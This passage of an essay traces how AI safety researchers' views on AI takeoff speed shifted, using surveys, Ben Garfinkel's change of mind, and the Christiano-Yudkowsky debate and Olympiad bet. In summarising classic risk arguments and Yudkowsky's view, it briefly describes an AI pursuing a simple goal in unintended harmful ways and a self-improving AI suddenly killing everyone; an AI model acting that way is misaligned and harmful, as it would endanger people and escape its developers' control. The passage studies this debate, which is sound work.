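| Summit attendees, February 2026 | 59 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% |

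The first two surveys were only nine months apart, and their respondents and wording differed enough to explain most of the rise. The 2026 figure could reflect a real change of opinion since 2020, a different guest list, or the inclusion of dangers unrelated to AI.

A comment on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objects to citing, without a caveat, surveys of OpenAI and DeepMind researchers who already work on long-term AI risk. As in Trammell's model, their agreement is weak evidence that the risk is serious. The objection is weaker when a survey is used to learn what members of the field believe, since they are then the right people to ask. Even then, the results can be skewed if the survey leaves out one employer or overrepresents another.

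### Following the same people

Surveying the same people repeatedly with the same questions, as in the panels Kiley and Vaisey used, would fix most of these problems. The closest study to this between 2015 and 2022 covered machine learning researchers in general. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues wrote in 2019 to all 352 people who had answered a 2016 survey about when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Eighty-four replied, and the team could match 49 of them to their earlier answers.

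Those 49 people had originally given even odds of such machines by 2062. Three years later, their combined forecast was 2076. The whole 2016 sample had given 2058, and a fresh sample of researchers in 2019 gave 2060. Comparing only those two samples would miss the 14-year shift among the people questioned twice.

A change of that size among 49 people could be chance. The fresh sample also answered a slightly different question, about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. Wording strongly affected answers in this survey. People who had to name the year by which the chance would reach a given percentage expected human-level AI 57% sooner than people who had to give the chance for a given year.

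The machine learning researchers did apparently revise some of their views substantially. In 2016 they expected AI to write a *New York Times* bestseller by 2059, and in 2019 a new sample expected this by 2034. Zhang and colleagues suggest that progress in language models caused the change. People may therefore change their forecasts quickly where they can see progress, and much less on a remote question like takeoff.

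No published survey questioned the same AI safety researchers repeatedly about their views on takeoff between 2015 and 2022. Clarke and colleagues surveyed people once and relied on their recollections, and Bensinger's respondents also answered only once. The organiser of the DeepMind exercise later wrote that they had not repeated it and that other groups seemed not to have tried it, though a few people had asked for the template.

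The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a larger panel, a three-year study of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public that started in 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that one round of questions covered whether AI will speed up its own development enough to cause an explosion in capabilities. Repeating those questions would show whether individuals change their minds about the main mechanism behind fast takeoff.

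The panel has already repeated a question about how important AI will be by 2040, using a ten-point scale that ranks technologies by their effect on society. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave about nine months apart. The experts' average rose by only 0.2 points. Across all the participants compared, 74% of forecasts stayed within one point of the first answer, 15% rose by more than a point and 11% fell by more than a point. Much of this change doesn't show in the average because the rises and falls partly offset each other.

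## Researchers who changed their minds, and those who did not

A survey can show that many people changed a belief without showing who they were or why they changed it. A few people have publicly described their views on takeoff more than once, or explained how they formed them. Nobody carried out repeated interviews between 2015 and 2022, so these dated statements are the closest substitute.

### Ben Garfinkel

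The most detailed account of a change of mind comes from Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. He graduated from Yale in 2016 and then began working on the long-run effects of AI. He at first found the arguments of Bostrom and Yudkowsky quite convincing, but in 2018 he gave a public talk about weaknesses in them.

In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), Garfinkel broke the usual disaster story into steps: one AI system makes a huge jump in ability, its makers give it a simple goal, and it pursues that goal in ways they never intended. He thought it unclear why anyone should expect the jump, and referred his audience to Grace and Christiano. He also thought the order of events looked wrong, because developers of machine learning systems usually choose the goal or the feedback before the system becomes capable. He did not see why human preferences should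 be too subtle for a machine to learn, since machines had already learned to recognise faces and fly helicopters, and nobody can write down exact rules for those either.

Garfinkel raised another objection in an interview for 80,000 Hours, *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). Some writers argue that we should expect AI to be harmful because most of the goals it could have would lead it to do harm. Garfinkel replied that most of the possible ways to build an aeroplane leave at least one window open, but engineers build them with the windows closed. The likelihood of harm therefore depends on whether the process that produces a technology favours harmless designs.

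More broadly, Garfinkel thought the classic arguments had received too little scrutiny given how much money and how many careers they had influenced. Apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, very little had been written on how an AI accident could become an existential catastrophe, and hardly any sceptical experts had examined that writing point by point. He had more sympathy for the newer arguments, but many of them consisted of a couple of recent blog posts. He would not have felt comfortable advising donors to spend millions, or large numbers of people to change career, based on those posts. He still thought AI safety was among the best things to work on, partly because so few people were doing it.

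In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel shared MacAskill's worry about people who keep a conclusion while replacing their reasons for it, and called this "justification drift". He gave up the main argument himself and kept recommending the field, so the warning applies to him too, although he was open about being less sure than before.

Because Garfinkel joined after 2015, polls in 2015 and 2022 would have counted him as an entrant and missed his change of mind.

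### What other people remembered

Garfinkel thought he was part of a wider change. In July 2020, he wrote in *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode* that many people had become more sceptical of the classic arguments over the previous two or three years. He remembered an earlier time when people wondered whether to encourage anyone to start a machine learning PhD, because AGI might arrive before they finished. He warned that this memory might be exaggerated, and said he was "a bit fuzzy" on what he had believed then.

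Garfinkel thought Christiano's 2018 essay had been quite influential. Its influence puzzled him because he saw no clear reason why somebody couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. New evidence about AI didn't seem to be the whole explanation, since machine learning had already largely replaced older approaches by the time Bostrom's book came out. Garfinkel suggested that people had deferred to one another too much and that newcomers with less gloomy views had gained influence. People in the field had also often underestimated how uncertain and how optimistic its leading figures were.

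If that last suggestion is right, some of the shift was an illusion. If people wrongly believed that all the leading researchers expected a sudden takeoff, the field would seem to change when those researchers explained their views. One commenter on Garfinkel's post thought Christiano might be an example, since he might always have had the concerns he published in those years.

The same commenter doubted that many individuals had changed their minds. On entering these circles in mid-2016, the commenter could already see a "MIRI view" and a rival one in Christiano's writing. By summer 2017, people at leading organisations were saying that something else had replaced Bostrom and Yudkowsky's picture of the risk. *Takeoff Speeds* appeared more than six months later, so it can't have caused this shift, although Christiano may have made the same points in conversation. Most people the commenter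 could think of who had a considered view in 2017 still held roughly the same one in 2020. The difference, according to the commenter, was that younger people who knew machine learning and tended to agree with Christiano had become prominent, including Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel.

Shah replied that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He pointed out that none of the three had started in machine learning. Before joining the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Shah was a doctoral student in programming languages and Gleave worked on distributed systems. Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach, not the other way round. The commenter accepted this and admitted to being a pure mathematician who had long been sceptical of agent foundations.

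Shah's correction weakens the idea that the field became gradualist by recruiting people with machine learning skills, at least for its best-known newcomers. But it doesn't mean those newcomers changed their minds. If Shah already disagreed with MIRI when he chose what to work on, his arrival is still an entry effect, though arguments helped produce it.

Garfinkel and the commenter may both have been right about the people they knew. The commenter allowed that large changes could have happened before mid-2017, or among people they rarely met. In the survey a month later, 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the older scenario. Either possibility would fit that result, because respondents were comparing their views with those of their first year in the field.

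The commenter had also watched people spend dozens of hours on structured conversations meant to help those with opposing views understand each other. The commenter thought these conversations had largely failed, but others wanted to spend much more time on them.

### People whose views stayed the same

Katja Grace doubted the older view long before the AI Impacts review of 2018. Garfinkel said that she and Robin Hanson had written good criticisms of the classic arguments more than a decade before 2020. Wei Dai, a longtime contributor to LessWrong, objected when Garfinkel seemed to suggest that nobody had noticed the problems earlier. Dai had discussed the weaknesses of the classic arguments on the site, and had been pessimistic about AI for reasons those arguments didn't fully capture.

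Hard and slow takeoff both had known supporters before 2015. Reducing Suffering's *Predictions AGI takeoff speed vs years worked commercial software* (2014) plots individual forecasters by which of the two they expected and how long they had worked on commercial software. Its author mainly chose people whose views were familiar and warned that the sample was not at all random, so the chart can't show how common each view was.

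MIRI's leaders also kept their view, but for a long time they said little about it publicly, and readers of the gradualist essays could easily have taken their silence for agreement. In *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds*, a MIRI colleague explained that Soares, Yudkowsky and others still disagreed with Christiano and thought the disagreement mattered. They hadn't replied properly, the colleague said, because they had other things to do and their views had many parts to explain.

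### Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued directly about *Takeoff Speeds* in a text chat on 14 September that year. Yudkowsky began with a long written response. He accepted that weaker systems would come before the decisive one, but did not accept that they would have large effects. As an example, he pointed out that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin that used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also expected regulation to keep useful AI out of much of the economy, so growth would stay at about 5% a year until an AI suddenly killed everyone.

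He compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each neutron releases a certain number of new ones on average. If that number is 0.999, a reaction starting with 1,000 neutrons would have fewer than one left after 10,000 generations, but if it is 1.001, there would be about 22 million. A very small improvement might carry an AI across a similar threshold.

Christiano thought the transition would take long enough for people to notice. At some point AI would double the speed of AI research. The next doubling might take six months, the one after that three, and so on. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to a year, so even his gradual picture ends in an explosion. But the world would already have changed a great deal by then.

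On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander wrote that he found Yudkowsky's nuclear comparison confusing, because any AI that can keep improving itself is already past the threshold in some sense. He thought Codex, an early programming assistant, had arguably started the loop of self-improvement. He concluded that Yudkowsky needed evidence of a large gap somewhere between Codex and superintelligence, and he didn't see any.

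Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a prediction they disagreed on that would be tested before the end of the world. Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large increase in the speed of programming well before takeoff. He also expected yearly spending on AI and its hardware to reach something like trillions of dollars, up from what he estimated was then $10 billion for AI research and $100 billion for hardware research. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He expected various jumps in Codex's ability over the years, and some imitators.

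Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky came around to the other's view, and they disagreed even about the recent past. Christiano thought that predictions based on Yudkowsky's views would have been much more wrong than right for 2015 to 2020. Yudkowsky, the best-known believer in sudden takeoff, admitted that he had been wrong about those years, but said that events had gone even further against Hanson's gradualism than he had expected. His examples included the Go program AlphaGo, the language model GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. This revision moved him further from the gradualists.

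By then Yudkowsky had largely given up on persuading people. He had written much longer essays against Hanson's arguments without success. He thought that when events contradicted a gradualist argument, perhaps a third of the people who believed it would notice, and they would then accept the next gradualist argument. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a summary of this and related discussions, attributes part of the difficulty to the participants' tendency to talk past each other.

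The audience moved slightly towards Yudkowsky. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the forecast probability of a slow takeoff, based on Christiano's definition, fell by about four percentage points after the debate, to 69%. In an informal poll, the median answer moved from 5 to 7 on a scale from 1 (strong agreement with Christiano) to 9 (strong agreement with Yudkowsky).

The poll's respondents were self-selected and may have included few safety researchers. Even so, a detailed argument about takeoff seems to have moved its audience in the opposite direction to the field. Christiano convinced Alexander, who had followed the debate since 2008, of one point on the gradualist side, that the comparison between chimpanzees and humans should not be given much weight.

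### A bet on the Mathematical Olympiad

In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky finally agreed to bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, recorded his own probability as 8% and Yudkowsky's as at least 16%. If an AI succeeded, Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, because log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1. If none did, Christiano would earn only log₂(0.92/0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

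Christiano also wrote in advance that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. That means he would treat the result as about 2.3 times as likely if a hard takeoff were coming as if it were not. His probability would rise less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

Christiano doubted that his bet with Yudkowsky tested much of their real disagreement. He claimed that progress is smooth in crowded fields, and few people had invested in getting machines to prove theorems. A commenter thought that most people in deep learning would have given a probability higher than 16%. This made Christiano uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to have the unusual prediction.

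Yudkowsky replied that they had settled on the Olympiad only after he had listed things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. These included programmers commonly earning $10 million a year and someone spending $10 trillion to train a single AI model. Christiano answered that he never expected to see many such programmers, and didn't expect such a model until after the world had faced the danger from AI. Almost four years after *Takeoff Speeds*, Yudkowsky, its best-known critic, was still misjudging what Christiano predicted.

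Yudkowsky won his bet with Christiano. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reports that systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, although only Google had officially entered. Christiano confirmed the result but gave no new estimate of the chance of a hard takeoff in the discussion of the bet.

Under the terms Christiano had set in advance, he should change his view by less than 20 points, because the AI systems failed on the hardest problem. *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that the ability wasn't new. Google had announced in May that one of its models had solved a medium-hard problem from that year's US olympiad, and an AI had reached silver-medal standard at the international contest in 2024. The gold medal came sooner than Christiano expected,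 but progress towards it was fairly gradual.

### The reasons people gave

The table covers people whose views on takeoff, or on the classic arguments, are on record with some indication of when they held them.

| Person | Start | Earlier view | Later view | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben Garfinkel | After graduating in 2016 | Found the classic arguments convincing | Doubted large jumps by 2018 | Arguments, and how machine learning works |
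| Rohin Shah | Joined a research centre founded in 2016 | Disagreed with MIRI's approach when choosing his own | Thinks gradual takeoff much more likely | Thought machine learning more promising |
| Katja Grace | Writing about AI by 2010 | Criticised the classic arguments | Thought a discontinuity unlikely in 2018 | The record of past technologies |
| Paul Christiano | Had a view distinct from MIRI's by 2016 | Expected a gradual takeoff in 2018 | Still did in 2022, with a 30% chance of a hard one | Weaker versions of a technology come first |
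| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Debating takeoff by 2008 | Expected a sudden takeoff | Still did in 2021, more strongly | Human evolution and recent AI systems |
| Nate Soares | Leading MIRI | Expected a sudden takeoff | Still did after the 2018 essays | Gave none at the time |
| Scott Alexander | Reader of the debate since 2008 | Not recorded | Gave the chimpanzee comparison less weight by 2022 | Christiano's reply to it |

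None of them was a safety researcher who expected a sudden takeoff in 2015 and later announced a switch to expecting a gradual one. The anonymous survey of 2020 makes it likely that such people exist. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky publicly changed his mind about how seriously to take the risk from AI, though not about takeoff. That change greatly affected who could find paid work in the field.

Most of the people in the table gave an argument as their reason, and nobody credited trusted colleagues. But the commenter who disagreed with Garfinkel remembered a lot of deference in 2016 and 2017, with people analysing cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. At one point there was a stir because "people at OpenAI had short timelines", although it was unclear which people, or how short. Anyone who picked up a view of takeoff this way could later give the argument for it as their reason, and might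 sincerely believe that it was.

### What larger models changed

The visible improvement in AI systems between 2015 and 2022 may explain why some people changed their minds, but its timing fits only part of the shift. People were already discussing the decline of the older view in 2017, three years before GPT-3 came out. AlphaGo came early enough, in 2016, but Yudkowsky counted it as evidence for sudden progress.

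People also drew opposite conclusions from the same models. In comments on the 2021 debate that Alexander later quoted, Matthew Barnett pointed out that successive GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard measure of how well a model predicts text. The blogger Gwern replied that nobody could have predicted from this measure when particular abilities would appear, and that a small improvement in the score might separate a useless model from a useful one. Yudkowsky thought the gradualists' smooth curves had no known relation to anything important. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast jobs, revenue or any other effect Yudkowsky chose.

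Where results from new models supported gradualism, they could have changed the field's average view in two ways. A veteran who sees language models improve steadily as they grow may stop expecting a sudden jump. A student who sees the same results may decide that AI is worth worrying about and join the field as a gradualist. Counting the veteran under conversion and the student under entry treats these as rival explanations, although both changes might have depended on the new models. *Takeoff Speeds* could also have had both effects, by convincing people already in the field, such as Garfinkel, and by giving others a reason to join.

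### Changes of view since 2022

AI's commercial success has since provided another test, because Yudkowsky didn't expect AI to have large economic effects before takeoff. One defender of gradual takeoff has calculated how much AI's growing revenue should count against Yudkowsky's view. A believer in fast takeoff might think AI's yearly revenue just before takeoff could be anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion, with each of the six tenfold steps equally likely. If revenue reaches $1 billion without a takeoff, two of the six steps have been ruled out, and the evidence favours a gradual takeoff by 3 to 2. At $100 billion it favours a gradual takeoff by 3 to 1, which would lower someone's confidence in a fast takeoff from 80% to 57%. The calculation assumes gradualists were certain that revenue would grow, which is a little generous to them.

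Other evidence has led people to expect faster change. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report gave 2052 as its central date for transformative AI. She later moved her own estimate to 2040, partly because Tom Davidson's work on takeoff convinced her. In Davidson's model, AI speeds up AI research, which is also the main mechanism behind a fast takeoff. Cotra was already in the field and a colleague's argument helped change her published estimate, so this is a clear case of persuasion, although the estimate was of when transformative AI would arrive rather than how fast takeoff would be.

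It is harder to find a named researcher who has switched from expecting a gradual takeoff to expecting a fast one since 2023. Christiano came closest, by saying in advance what would change his mind and then losing the bet. Experts have kept revising related forecasts, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel shows. Some safety researchers probably also changed their views on takeoff between 2015 and 2022, though they had much less new evidence to react to.

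### Who leaves a public record

Researchers who still think what they thought five years ago usually have less reason to write about it than those who changed their minds, unless somebody asks. The MIRI colleague spoke up because readers might have mistaken silence for agreement, and the commenter described people's unchanged views only because Garfinkel had described a shift. Embarrassment may also keep people quiet. One researcher who still expects a sudden takeoff has described colleagues laughing that anyone ever believed in it.

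If researchers who change their minds are more likely to say so publicly than those who do not, public statements can greatly overstate how common such changes are. For example, if 20 of 100 researchers change their minds and half of them announce it, there will be ten announcements. If one in 20 of the other 80 says publicly that nothing has changed, there will be four more statements. A reader who collected all 14 would find that 71% came from people who had changed their minds, though only 20% of the researchers had.

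The best-known people skew the record in the other direction, making changes of mind look rarer than they were. Yudkowsky and Christiano have written far more about takeoff than almost anyone else, and someone who has publicly defended a position for years has more to lose by abandoning it. A junior researcher could change their mind without anyone outside the office hearing about it.

The 2014 chart would be a good starting point for a fairer record because it shows where particular people stood before the field grew. Someone could ask everyone on it what they had expected in 2015, 2018 and 2022, and check the answers against old emails and drafts. This would include people who never announced whether they had changed their minds, but only those whose views one author happened to know.
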